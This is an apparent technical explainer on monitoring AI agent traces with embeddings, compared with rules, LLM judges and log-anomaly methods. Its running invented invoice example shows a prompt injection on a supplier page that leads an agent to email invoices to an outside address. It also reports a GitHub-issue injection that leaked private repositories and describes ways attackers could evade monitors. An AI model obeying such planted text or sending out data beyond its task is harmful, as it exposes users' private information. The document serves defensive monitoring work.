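# Embedding AI agent actions, retrieved sources and tool outputs in a shared space for monitoring

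## What an agent records and what an embedding is

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool can be any program the model can start, such as a file reader, a web browser or a mail client. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a document from an open-source project that standardises software logs, applies the word "agent" to a model that has such tools and can plan and execute a task "in a self-directed fashion". Because the agent picks its own steps, nobody knows in advance exactly which files it will open or which messages it will send, so the people responsible for it have to find out from the record it leaves.

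That record is usually long. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) write in *Divergent Paths* that one attempt at a task often takes 10 to more than 100 exchanges with tools and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of what goes wrong triggers no alert. In *Taxi*, a technical report on a system for analysing millions of agent steps, Dar (2026) mentions bugs that never produce an error message, agents that quietly go beyond what they were asked to do, and the same needless step repeated across thousands of attempts.

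Monitoring means searching these records for such cases, during the task or after it. One family of methods converts each entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares entries by the distance between their embeddings.

### One run, entry by entry

In an invented example, a clerk at a small company asks an agent to summarise this month's invoices, and the software around the agent logs the following.

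| Entry | Time | Parent | What went out | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 09:00:00 | none | The clerk's request: summarise this month's invoices | |
| 1 | 09:00:04 | 0 | Tool `read_file`, path `invoices/northgate.pdf` | Northgate Supplies, invoice 4471, €1,840, due on the 30th; payment terms on the supplier's website |
| 2 | 09:00:09 | 0 | Tool `open_page`, the supplier's payment-terms page | The terms, followed by a line telling any AI system that processes the page to email the open invoices to a given address |
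| 3 | 09:00:15 | 0 | Tool `send_email`, to that address, outside the company, with the invoice attached | Message sent |
| 4 | 09:00:21 | 0 | The agent's answer to the clerk: one invoice, Northgate Supplies, €1,840, due on the 30th | |

A run is the whole attempt, from request to answer; many papers call it a trajectory or rollout. An action is anything the agent emits, either a message or a tool call with its arguments. This run has four actions. An observation is what comes back after an action. Here the observations are the text of the invoice, the text of the web page and the mail program's confirmation, "Message sent"; in other runs, an observation can also be a user's reply. A step is one action and the observation that follows it. The last step here has no observation because the run ends with the answer. All three observations are tool outputs, but only the invoice and the web page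 are also retrieved sources, which are documents the agent fetched and read during the run. The trace is the stored record of the run, including its text, times and identifiers.

In symbols, Gill and colleagues write a run as

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$$

where $x$ is the task, $a_t$ the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation after it. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) uses nearly the same notation and adds the rule by which the run grows:

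$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \tau_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the run so far and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given the task and $\tau_t$. In the invoice run, the supplier's page was part of $\tau_t$ by the time the agent chose step 3. The model received the page's text as input, just as it had received the clerk's request, so a sentence written by a stranger could influence what the agent did next. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

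The email came after the page and went to the address on it, which is strong circumstantial evidence that the sentence influenced the agent. But if the clerk's company had a standing instruction to forward invoices to an outside bookkeeper, an email at the same point in the run would be routine.

Papers define a step differently, which affects any comparison of their numbers. *TrajAD* (2026) includes three things in each step, the third being the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning but leave it out of their representation. Dar counts each message, tool call and observation as a separate step, so the invoice run has eight steps by Dar's count and four by the definition above.

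### What a trace stores

Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* is an example of a trace format. Harbor, a software framework for running agents, converts the logs of several agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, into this format. Each entry has a sequence number, a timestamp, a source (system, user or agent) and the text of the message. An agent's entry can also include its reasoning, the number of tokens it used and their cost. Each tool call has an identifier, a function name and arguments. Each result in the observation repeats the identifier of the call that produced it, so outputs can be matched to calls even when an agent makes several at once.

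The parent column in the table comes from general software logging. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes a trace as a set of spans. Each span is one unit of work, with a name, a start time, an end time and the identifier of its parent, which is the larger operation it belongs to. The top span has no parent. All four steps of the invoice run have the same parent, the clerk's request, so the parent field does not connect the email to the web page. OpenTelemetry also has an optional "span link" for marking that one span led to another, but software has to identify the connection before it can add a link, and no software in this run does. A monitor therefore has to infer the connection from the content of the two entries.

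OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists standard field names for agent traces, including the tool's name, arguments and result, the search query, the retrieved documents, and the identifiers of the agent and the conversation. A trace can follow these conventions and still lack enough text to embed. The entry for a retrieved document should include at least an identifier and a relevance score, but it need not include the document's text. Full messages are an opt-in field because they may contain private information, and the logging software may shorten them. If the company's log kept only a document number for the supplier's page, no later method could recover the line addressed to AI systems.

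### Encoders, embeddings and cosine similarity

An encoder is a model that turns text or other data into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Every vector from a given encoder has the same length, so a five-word command and a five-page contract each become, for example, 3,072 numbers. Gill and colleagues apply an encoder with vectors of that length, text-embedding-3-large, to every action and every observation. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) builds a detector of faulty runs on a much smaller encoder, with 384 numbers per vector.

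The vector is the embedding of the text. Its numbers are coordinates that place the text at a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A single coordinate rarely means anything that a person could name. The point's position relative to other points is what matters, because the encoder's training has moved texts of similar meaning together and texts of different meaning apart. Encoders trained separately arrange their spaces in unrelated ways, so the distance between two entries is meaningful only if the same encoder, or encoders trained to work together, produced both vectors.

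The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. *Towards Automated Domain Model Extraction from Source Code* (2026), which uses embeddings to compare pieces of software, gives the standard formula:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$, the top is $12 + 12 = 24$ and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$, which means the angle is small. For $a$ and $(4, -3)$, the top is $12 - 12 = 0$, so the similarity is 0 and the vectors are perpendicular. Doubling $a$ to $(6, 8)$ doesn't change either similarity, because only direction matters. Similarity ranges from 1, for vectors that point the same way, to −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions.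 Methods that need a distance commonly use 1 minus the similarity, as *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) does to compare what people type to chatbots.

According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), the kind of similarity an embedding captures depends entirely on what the encoder was trained to do. An encoder that learned to place paraphrases together may not place a question next to its correct answer, because the two use very different words. The entries of a trace differ even more. For example, the call that opens the supplier's page is a tool name with an address, and the observation after it is several paragraphs of commercial prose.

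Still, putting such different kinds of record into one shared space lets us use the same distance measure to check whether an action fits the task, resembles past behaviour, or echoes something the agent read. In the invoice run, the email would ideally be far from the clerk's request and the steps of earlier invoice runs, and close to the last line of the supplier's page.

### Precision, recall and other measures

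A detector built on such distances gives each step or run an anomaly score, a number that says how far it lies from a baseline of past behaviour, and flags everything above some threshold. Suppose it goes through 1,000 runs of which 20 are bad, and it flags 30, of which 15 really are bad. Researchers then report some of these figures:

- Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad: 15 of 30, or 0.50.
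- Recall is the share of bad runs that the detector flags: 15 of 20, or 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which comes to 0.60 here.
- The false-positive rate is the share of good runs that the detector flags: 15 of 980, or about 1.5%.
- AUROC is the chance that a random bad run gets a higher score than a random good one: 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect.

Unlike AUROC, the first four depend on the chosen threshold. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing detectors, but it gives little indication of how many false alarms a working system would raise at the threshold its owner picks.

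Precision and F1 also depend heavily on how common bad runs are. If the same detector, with its recall of 0.75 and false-positive rate of 1.5%, is tested on a set where half the runs are bad, its precision rises to 0.98 and its F1 to about 0.85. If 2 runs in 1,000 are bad, only about one alarm in eleven is genuine. Published F1 scores often come from balanced sets, as do Advani's scores of 0.88 to 0.94. For two further collections, which contain only anomalous runs, Advani reports only recall. Recall alone is easy to raise, since a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1.

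### Fixed rules and a second language model

Embeddings compete with two other ways of monitoring an agent, and both have real strengths.

One is a set of fixed rules. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a system that checks rules while the agent runs, each made up of a triggering event, some conditions and a list of responses. For the invoice run, someone could write a rule that, when the agent calls the mail tool and the recipient is outside the company, holds the message and asks the clerk. That rule would have stopped the email with almost no computation and no encoder. *AgentSpec* also allows a softer response, in which the system reports the violation to the agent and the agent proposes a corrected action. But a person has to foresee each case. If the page had contained an instruction to paste the invoices into a web form, a rule about email would not have applied.

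Rules can also search a finished trace for text patterns, which Dar considers a good use of them. Tool names, error messages and the shape of arguments recur so regularly that plain text search is enough to answer a surprisingly wide range of questions about what agents did. But Dar's comparison of methods rates the coverage of such patterns as only partial, because they find only the steps whose wording matches, while embeddings can assign every step to some category by proximity.

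The other alternative is a second language model, often called a judge or monitor, that reads the trace and gives a verdict. It can apply a definition written in ordinary language ("did the agent send data to anyone the user had not mentioned?") to cases that nobody foresaw. It is also slower. In Advani's tests, three judges reached over the internet took between 557 and 735 milliseconds per run, against 32 for the embedding-based detector on a graphics processor. The best judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was slightly more accurate on the balanced test, with an F1 of 0.95 against 0.92. It is a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably do better.

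Half a second hardly matters for a single email, but the expense matters over millions of steps. Dar is presenting a system designed to avoid that expense, and calls it prohibitive to have a language model review every run at production volumes. That word is too strong for at least some companies, since OpenAI has reported that it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which has access to everything the agent saw and did. However, such a monitor has a weakness, because to judge the invoice run it has to read the supplier's page, including the line addressed to any AI system that processes it.

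## How agent action sequences differ from user interaction logs

A user interaction log is a list of events such as logins, clicks, page views, search queries and downloads, each with a time and an account name. The software's developers decide in advance which types of event exist, so a year of an employee's work becomes a long sequence of a few event types. Methods for finding trouble in such logs are mature. Some also work on agent traces, but others depend on facts about people or ordinary programs that don't hold for agents.

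### A baseline for each person

Security teams' standard approach is user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). The software learns what each account normally does and raises an alert when the account does something else, which helps when an attacker has stolen a valid password. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a design with baselines for each person or machine in 16 areas. Some alerts are for novelty, meaning a pair that never occurred during the learning period, such as a person and a new device. Others are for volume, which the design measures by a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a figure and its average. If a clerk usually downloads 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, a day with 90 downloads has a z-score of 5. Work at an hour when the person is almost never active also raises an alert.

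People's habits drift, so the baseline has to move. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) tracks each user's logins and downloads with an exponentially weighted moving average, which in its usual form is

$$m_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)\,m_{t-1}$$

where $x_t$ is today's count, $m_t$ the updated baseline and $\lambda$ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the baseline moves. The same system compares a user's data exports with those of colleagues in similar roles and scores only the clear outliers.

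These methods produce errors even for human users. A healthcare security leader quoted in Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* described an authorised user who might log in several times in three months and then not return for six months or a year. An alert on long absences would flag this user, even though the pattern is normal for their job.

### DeepLog and next-event prediction

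User and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) mostly counts events, but their order also matters. In *DeepLog*, Du, Li and colleagues (2017) treated log entries as words from a small vocabulary and trained a neural network to predict the next one. They worked on server logs, but the technique can be applied to any sequence of event identifiers.

DeepLog first strips each message down to a "log key", the fixed text that a programmer typed into the source code. "Took 10 seconds to build instance" becomes "Took * seconds to build instance". A program contains a fixed number of such messages, so the number of keys is fixed too: 29 in the logs of HDFS, a distributed file system, and 40 in those of OpenStack, which manages virtual machines. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence item by item and carries a summary forward, then takes the last $h$ keys and estimates the probability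 of each possible next one:

$$\Pr(m_t = k_i \mid m_{t-h}, \ldots, m_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is the key at position $t$ and $k_i$ is one of the possible keys. DeepLog accepts the actual key as normal if it is among the $g$ most probable. In the HDFS test, $h$ was 10 and $g$ was 9, so an event passed if its key was among the 9 most probable of 29. DeepLog labeled a whole session abnormal if any event in it failed. After training on 4,855 normal sessions, less than 1% of the data, it raised 833 false alarms over 553,366 normal sessions and missed 619 abnormal ones, which gives an F1 score of 0.96.

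Server logs are so regular that much simpler models perform nearly as well. An n-gram model, which counts how often each key follows the ones just before it, reached an F1 of 0.94 in the same test. *Pinpointing Anomaly Events in Logs from Stability Testing* (Mäntylä and Varela, 2022) found that an n-gram model predicted the next HDFS event slightly more accurately than an LSTM (0.904 against 0.900), while the LSTM was slightly more accurate on logs from Android tests.

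DeepLog relies on two conditions that don't hold for an agent. The source code must fix the set of possible events, and an attacker must be unable to change that code to alter what it logs.

### Free text and outside influence

DeepLog's parser would turn the invoice run into "read_file *", "open_page *", "send_email *". The asterisk replaces the recipient's address, so an email to the company's bookkeeper and an email to a thief have the same key. DeepLog checks the values it strips out with a separate model for each key, but that model predicts numbers, such as the seconds since the last message, and raises an alarm when its error is unusually large. The text of an email isn't numeric, so the error can't be measured the same way. The problem is worse with general tools, since a single shell tool can read a file or delete a database. A detector for agents therefore has to consider the arguments,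 which is the main reason to use an encoder.

UEBA's novelty alerts would work better here. The design in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* flags a job that connects to a new outside destination, and a similar check on email addresses would probably have caught the email. Such an alarm is useful and needs few resources for an agent that only handles invoices, but it would go off constantly for an agent that researches suppliers on the web, because almost every run includes new destinations.

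A user log records that a person opened a page but not the page's text. This matters little for people, because their next click rarely depends on the exact text, but a log of an agent's actions that leaves out the text would hide any prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) reports a case from a study by the network company Cisco in which someone hid instructions in an issue (a bug report or request) on the code-sharing site GitHub. An agent that read the issue then sent out data from private repositories. Few agents are designed in a way that prevents such attacks. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) covers an assessment of 100 agents, 98% of which combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to act on the outside world.

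A detector therefore has to process the agent's observations as well as its actions, because the observations may contain the cause of a bad action. An outsider writes part of this input and can try to make the resulting steps look ordinary. If the line on the supplier's page had asked for the invoices "for monthly reconciliation", the email that followed might have looked much more like routine invoice work.

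### Schedules, paths and updates

Working hours are a much weaker clue in an agent's log than in a person's. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, written by a security executive at the vendor Exabeam, points out that an agent may legitimately run around the clock and contact dozens of services within seconds. Simon Hunt, an executive at another vendor, Securonix, still lists unusual hours and a jump in data volume among the signs worth investigating. The two views are compatible if "unusual" means unusual for that particular agent, but neither executive offers measurements.

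A baseline for an individual agent requires a history of its activity, and many agents have little. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026), the vendor Arrakis Security found that 76% of the enabled agents it examined had not run in 60 days. Some of them work on a monthly or quarterly schedule. An agent that runs once a quarter produces only four runs a year, too few for a reliable z-score.

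Agents also solve the same task in many different ways. In experiments by Du and colleagues, a little variety was enough to defeat one detection method. In one of their OpenStack logs, a virtual machine could be stopped and restarted, paused or suspended up to three times each during its life. Invariant mining, an older method that looks for fixed relations between the counts of different events, flagged almost every machine and had a precision of 2%. Its precision rose to 83% on a log in which machines were only created and deleted. Agents' actions can vary much more than this. An agent asked for the month's invoices might open the files one by one or write a short script that reads them all, and both are fine. A rare sequence is therefore weak evidence of trouble unless the detector has seen many runs of the same task or can recognise that different sequences achieve the same result.

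An employee's habits change over months, but an agent's behaviour can change in an afternoon if a company replaces its model or edits its instructions. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the moving average above takes 22 days to close 90% of the gap between old and new behaviour. During those three weeks, ordinary runs would look suspicious, and a real attack would be hard to pick out from the false alarms. DeepLog adjusts its weights when users report false alarms, but this suits occasional mistakes better than a sudden change in nearly every run.

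Written instructions alone can change an agent's habits. In *FileGram*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 20 profiles of imaginary office workers and had it perform 32 tasks as each of them. Under one profile, the agent might read documents from start to finish and file everything in nested folders, while under another it might search for what it needed and leave all its files in one place. Human checkers confirmed that the traces clearly reflected the profiles. A UEBA baseline records habits like these, so it is sensible to store the version of the model and of its instructions with every run, and to keep a separate baseline for each version. A company can also rerun old tasks on a new version before release, to have something to compare the first live runs with.

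### Borrowed permissions and written assignments

An agent often has no account of its own, so it logs in as a person and acts with that person's permissions, as Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) explains. The article covers a survey by the vendor Trellix, in which 78% of 600 chief information security officers count AI agents and other machine identities as part of their insider risk. In the clerk's UEBA record, the email to the outside address would look like something she did. If the agent uses her account for months, her baseline will expand to include work at machine speed, and an intruder who steals her password will be harder to notice.

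Delegation makes agent activity harder to monitor. Some of the agents that Arrakis examined could pass a task to a second agent with its own credentials, so the first agent received results that it had no permission to produce itself. The baselines in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* follow one entity over time and don't correlate across entities, so each agent's activity may look normal by itself. A trace should therefore record who assigned the task, which agent carried it out and whose permissions it used. That information is hard to recover afterwards. For example, one software company's security chief said that when AI activity lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine, the security team may see the network traffic but not know which agent produced it.

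Agents are easier to monitor than people in one respect, because an agent's trace usually starts with the request, while user logs don't record why an employee opened a file. A detector can compare the email with "summarise this month's invoices" without any history, which is valuable when an agent is new or has just been given a new model. The TechRadar article recommends checking whether the sequence of actions still fits the objective, because actions that are legitimate individually can be harmful together. This check will produce its own false alarms. For example, opening the supplier's payment terms was reasonable even though the clerk never asked the agent to do it. A standing instruction to forward invoices to a bookkeeper may also be in the agent's general instructions rather than in the request, so the comparison has to include both.

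### One signal with opposite meanings

If normal behaviour varies between agents, the size of that variation matters. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, analysed 64,380 runs in which agents tried to repair real faults in Python software. The faults came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 with tests that determine whether a repair worked. The runs covered 126 combinations of a language model and a framework, the software that supplies the model with tools, instructions and a workflow. The 43 frameworks had no common log format, so the researchers needed 45 parsers to read the logs.

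They summarised each combination by 16 features. These include the shares of exploring, editing and testing among the actions, the length of the runs, how early the editing starts, how often errors occur and how often one error follows another. They compressed the features to three dimensions and applied k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. It produced five types:

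| Type | Combinations | Median turns | Share of exploration in the first quarter of the run | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, exploratory | 24 | 44 | 18% | 42.1% |
| Moderate, iterative | 21 | 37 | 42% | 57.6% |
| Broad, diverse | 48 | 40 | 34% | 49.8% |
| Compact, linear | 8 | 10 | 32% | 42.1% |
| Compact, exploration first | 25 | 14 | 96% | 46.3% |

The researchers chose five types because they considered the extra distinction useful, although a standard measure of how well clusters separate favoured four (0.40 against 0.32). The exact boundaries therefore deserve little weight. The same framework can also fall into different types depending on the model it uses. For example, mini-swe-agent produces short runs with weak models and runs of more than 40 turns with strong ones.

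The more important result concerns what each feature says about success. For each feature, in each combination, Ma and colleagues compared the successful runs with the failed ones by computing

$$r = 1 - \frac{2U}{n_1 n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of successful and failed runs. There are $n_1 n_2$ ways to pair a successful run with a failed one, and $U$ counts the pairs in which the successful run has the higher value. A positive $r$ therefore means that success goes with lower values. For run length the average $r$ was 0.32, so the successful run was the shorter one in about 66% of pairs. The combinations largely agreed on this, 111 against 4.

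Runs with fewer errors succeeded more often in 47 combinations and less often in 48. Chance would also give a nearly even split if errors had no real connection with success. But the researchers estimate that sampling noise could not explain 69% of the variation between combinations, so at least part of the difference seems real. They offer a plausible but untested explanation that errors are a sign of persistent repair in a framework built around quick rounds of editing and testing, and a sign that the agent is lost in one that explores at length. Different combinations also solved partly different faults, so task difficulty might account for some of the reversals.

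Ma and colleagues also asked whether frameworks or models cause such disagreements. The framework explained 64% of the variation in how strongly run length predicts success, and the model's family explained 10%. The framework's percentages are inflated because there were 43 labels to fit, and even randomly shuffled labels explained 33% on average. The 64% is still well above that level. For error rate, the framework explained 35.5%, which is close to chance, so nobody knows yet which part of the system makes errors a good or a bad sign. "Framework" also includes the instructions given to the model, and the study can't separate their effect from that of the tools.

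The outcome measured here is whether a repair passed its tests, which is different from whether the agent behaved safely. Still, if an alarm is tuned on one framework to treat frequent errors as a sign of failure, that relationship could be reversed in about half of the others. A baseline should therefore come from the same combination of model and framework as the runs being monitored.

### What security teams report

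In a survey published in November 2026 by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, 46% of security professionals said they were "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. About two in five said they were very or extremely effective, according to Help Net Security. The survey covered 525 people at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*.

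Some of the other survey answers are hard to reconcile with that. About 72% of respondents said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human identities than by people, yet 76.2% said they kept baselines for user sign-ins and only about half said they did so for agents. They may have been thinking of backup scripts and similar accounts, which do the same thing every night. Respondents were judging their own work in a survey by a vendor, and nobody tested the baselines. Abnormal AI's own field security chief, Patricia Titus, blames poor inventories of agents and unclear ownership, as well as tools that "lean more toward human behavior".

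### Clio groups conversations by what people ask

Chat logs are closer to agent traces than click logs are, because they are free text. The best-known system for analysing chat logs at scale is Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model reads each conversation and extracts short descriptions called facets, such as the task the user wants done. An encoder turns one of these facets into a vector, k-means groups the vectors, and a language model writes a title and summary for each group. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

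Grouping conversations by request is good at revealing coordinated misuse. Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the cluster exposed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed.

The same grouping would hide the problem in the invoice run. Because the clerk asked for a summary of invoices, the run would join a large, harmless cluster of similar requests, and the email would not affect its position. Clio also normally discards small clusters to protect privacy; *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of whether the system can leak private information, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of "small". Anthropic's safety team skips that step, but Tamkin and colleagues still consider Clio unsuitable for rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They also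 note that it analyses conversations, not the real-world actions that result from them.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, then ran Clio on conversations that involved computer use to look for harms nobody had predicted. A Clio facet could also describe what the agent did instead of what the user wanted, but one short description can easily omit one step out of a hundred. If each step has its own vector, an email the agent sends can be grouped with other outgoing emails, whatever the user asked for.

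### Sessions, process mining and sequence models

Many older log-analysis methods still work on agents. Log analysts usually start by dividing a log into sessions, which for HDFS are all the entries about one block of data. An agent's run is a natural session, and its identifier is already in the trace. When several tasks write to one log at once and identifiers are missing, Du and colleagues separate the tasks by co-occurrence, joining two log keys into one task if, say, the second directly follows the first more than 90% of the time. Agents working in parallel also mix their entries, but their steps are less predictable than log keys, so it is safer to record the identifiers from the start.

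Process mining, which reconstructs a typical workflow from many logs, also applies to agent runs. DeepLog builds such a workflow as a graph to help engineers understand an alarm. If "Deleting instance files" should follow "Instance destroyed successfully" but an error appears instead, the graph shows that the failure happened during cleanup. Ma and colleagues built a comparable graph for each agent run. They labelled every turn with one of six kinds of action, whether the previous turn had produced an error, and whether the turn fell in the first, middle or last third of the run, which allows at most $6 \times 2 \times 3 = 36$ labels. These labels were enough to detect loops, even though they leave out the actions' arguments. Successful runs returned to earlier patterns less often than failed runs in 113 combinations, and the reverse was true in only 3. Looping is therefore a fairly dependable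 warning sign across frameworks, though the alarm threshold has to be set for each one.

Sequence models have changed more. *LogGPT* (2023) replaces DeepLog's LSTM with a GPT-style model but still predicts log keys and checks whether the actual one is among the most probable. LogAnomaly, which *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) describes, predicts the next message from a sequence of embeddings instead of keys. This change matters more for agents because a message in new wording no longer falls outside the model's vocabulary. LogAnomaly outperformed earlier methods on two public collections of logs, but those logs came from ordinary software, whose messages are far more alike than the entries of an agent's trace.

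## Turning actions, sources and tool outputs into vectors

Software puts a trace into a shared space by splitting it into records, writing each record as text, truncating or dividing the long ones, passing each text to an encoder and storing the vectors. Each stage affects what can be found later by comparing the vectors.

### Splitting the trace into records

Agent frameworks store their runs in incompatible layouts. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) handled five of them in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, a study of how to choose a small set of test tasks to rerun after each update to a coding agent. One framework writes its actions as a flat list, while another nests them inside a search tree. The researchers wrote a parser that converts every layout into the same fields, then checked automatically that each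 parsed action and observation appeared word for word in the original log. They also compared 20 runs with the logs by hand and found no mistakes. A monitor needs a check like this because it can't examine a step that the parser has lost.

The software also has to separate each record from the next. According to *Agent-R1* (2025), which describes a framework for training agents, existing training software often stores a run as a list of messages or one long sequence of tokens. The framework instead marks the boundaries of each step, so it can identify which tokens form a complete action and what feedback that action triggered.

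Some agents call several tools in one turn. For two models that did so, Gill and colleagues treated each call as a separate step. For a third, they bundled all the calls in a turn and joined the results. They hadn't planned this difference, so they tried both versions on 25 tasks for one model and 23 for another. The AUROC for predicting which runs would succeed changed by no more than 0.01. Bundling is probably riskier in security monitoring, where one harmful call could be hidden among five ordinary ones.

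### Separate vectors or one for each step

An action and its observation can each have a vector, or they can share one. Gill and colleagues encode them separately and, for some analyses, concatenate the two vectors into one of 6,144 numbers per step. Ayyad and colleagues join the two texts and encode them as a single string.

Gill and colleagues compared separate and paired vectors on nine combinations of benchmark and model, using simple classifiers to predict success from the average of a run's vectors. Paired vectors did better in all nine, but by at most 0.017 AUROC.

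Pairs can also blur a difference that matters. If every vector has length 1, the cosine similarity of two pairs is the average of the similarity between their actions and the similarity between their observations:

$$\cos([a;o],[a';o']) = \frac{\cos(a,a') + \cos(o,o')}{2}$$

Here $a$ and $o$ are the action and observation of one step, and $a'$ and $o'$ are those of the step it is compared with. The mail program in the invoice run returns "Message sent" for every email, so the observations of any two email steps have a similarity of 1. If the email to the stranger has a similarity of 0.6 to an ordinary email, the two action-observation pairs have a similarity of 0.8, and the distance between them is half the distance between the emails alone.

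Together, the vectors for a call and its output contain 6,144 numbers, so they also can't be compared directly with a web page's 3,072. Joining the two texts before embedding them avoids this, but several paragraphs of output may then influence the vector more than a one-line call. It's safer to store separate vectors, since software can combine them later.

### Writing each record as text

For an action, Gill and colleagues write out the agent's message, followed by the name of the function it called and its arguments. Step 3 of the invoice run would become `send_email` with the recipient, the text and the name of the attachment. For an observation, they use the tool's result or the user's reply. If a field is empty, they encode a fixed placeholder so that every step produces two vectors.

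They also tried adding the agent's written reasoning on one benchmark, using the only one of their three models that revealed it. Prediction hardly changed, with an AUROC of 0.906 with the reasoning and 0.910 without it. This is limited evidence, and it only concerns predicting task success. Reasoning may be more useful for detecting an agent that intends to do something it shouldn't.

Much of the text in raw records has little to do with behaviour. To find random identifiers, Ayyad and colleagues replaced each letter with "c" and each digit with "d", so that "3f8a2b" became "dcdcdc", and counted how many different strings shared each pattern. One type of random seed appeared 491 times with 491 different values. They reviewed such patterns by hand, then replaced the strings with labels. They also deleted words that gave away the result of a run, such as "passed", and boilerplate, including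 a command prefix that appeared 79,431 times.

To check the cleaning, they trained a simple classifier to predict success from the words in a run. After the cleaning, its accuracy fell from 68.9% to 65.7% on one collection and rose slightly on two others. It now relied on engineering terms such as "scope" instead of "passed" and the names of software projects.

This cleaning suits comparisons of how agents work, but the rules also masked file paths. A similar rule for email addresses would hide the recipient, as DeepLog's parser does. A monitor can avoid this by keeping the original values in separate fields next to the vector.

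### Raw text or a plain-language summary

A technical call and the request behind it may share no words, so an encoder may not detect that they are related. In *Beyond Single-Shot*, Fang and Glass (2026) give the example of a user who wants to "make this audio recording high quality". The relevant function is `lfilter`, whose parameters are named `b`, `a` and `x` and whose description is about filtering data along one dimension.

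A language model can help by describing each record in ordinary words before the encoder processes it. For step 3, it might write "sent the Northgate invoice to an address outside the company". Fang and Glass tested a similar idea by having a language model add example requests to each tool's description. They measured search results with nDCG@10, which is higher when the right tools appear near the top of the first ten results. On test sets from three familiar sources, the score rose from 43.3 to 51.5 out of 100, but on a wide range of other datasets it fell from 29.8 to 28.4. Plain-language additions therefore need testing on the tools the company uses.

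Summaries also add a language-model call for every record, and they can leave out the one argument that matters. A model that writes summaries is as exposed to injected instructions as a language-model judge. An encoder is safer against injection because it only returns numbers, although an attacker can still choose words that move the vector. One compromise is to encode the raw text of everything and summarise only the agent's actions, which are shorter and less likely to contain injected instructions.

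### Cutting and dividing long outputs

Every encoder limits the length of its input, and the limit for text-embedding-3-large is 8,192 tokens. In the function-calling tests, Gill and colleagues cut all texts to 8,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens of English. Ayyad and colleagues chose an encoder with a window of 8,192 tokens so that long error messages would fit uncut.

At 500 words a page, a 50-page contract has about 25,000 words, or 150,000 characters, so a cut at 8,000 characters would keep fewer than three pages. An attacker who knew this could put an instruction in the discarded text, for example on page 40.

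The alternative is to divide the document into pages or paragraphs and encode each piece. Very small pieces can lose context. For example, "send them to the address below" means little without the sentence before it. Overlapping neighbouring pieces by a few sentences reduces this problem but produces more vectors.

### Encoding and storing

Once the texts are ready, the encoder turns each one into a vector. The vector doesn't record when something happened or which call produced it, so the software has to store these facts with it. A useful entry includes:

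- the type of record, such as an action, a retrieved source or another tool output
- the time, the run's identifier and the parent step
- the identifier of the tool call, and for a divided document the number of the piece
- the name and version of the encoder
- a link to the original text.

Each record's timestamp lets a monitor compare the email only with things the agent had already read. If the company changes its encoder, the old vectors will be useless, and the software will need the linked text to encode every record again.

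Storage is manageable for most uses. At four bytes per number, a vector of 3,072 numbers takes up about 12 kilobytes. A run of 100 steps with two vectors per step needs about 2.5 megabytes, and a million such runs would need about 2.5 terabytes. Nomic Embed v1.5, the encoder Ayyad and colleagues used, produces vectors of 768 numbers, which would need a quarter of the storage.

### The invoice run as vectors

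The table illustrates the calculation with invented three-coordinate vectors, one for the clerk's request and one for each of three records from the run.

| Record | Vector | Similarity to the task | Similarity to the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: summarise the invoices | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 | 0.36 |
| Opening the invoice | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Web page | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.17 | 0.94 |
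| Email | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 1 |

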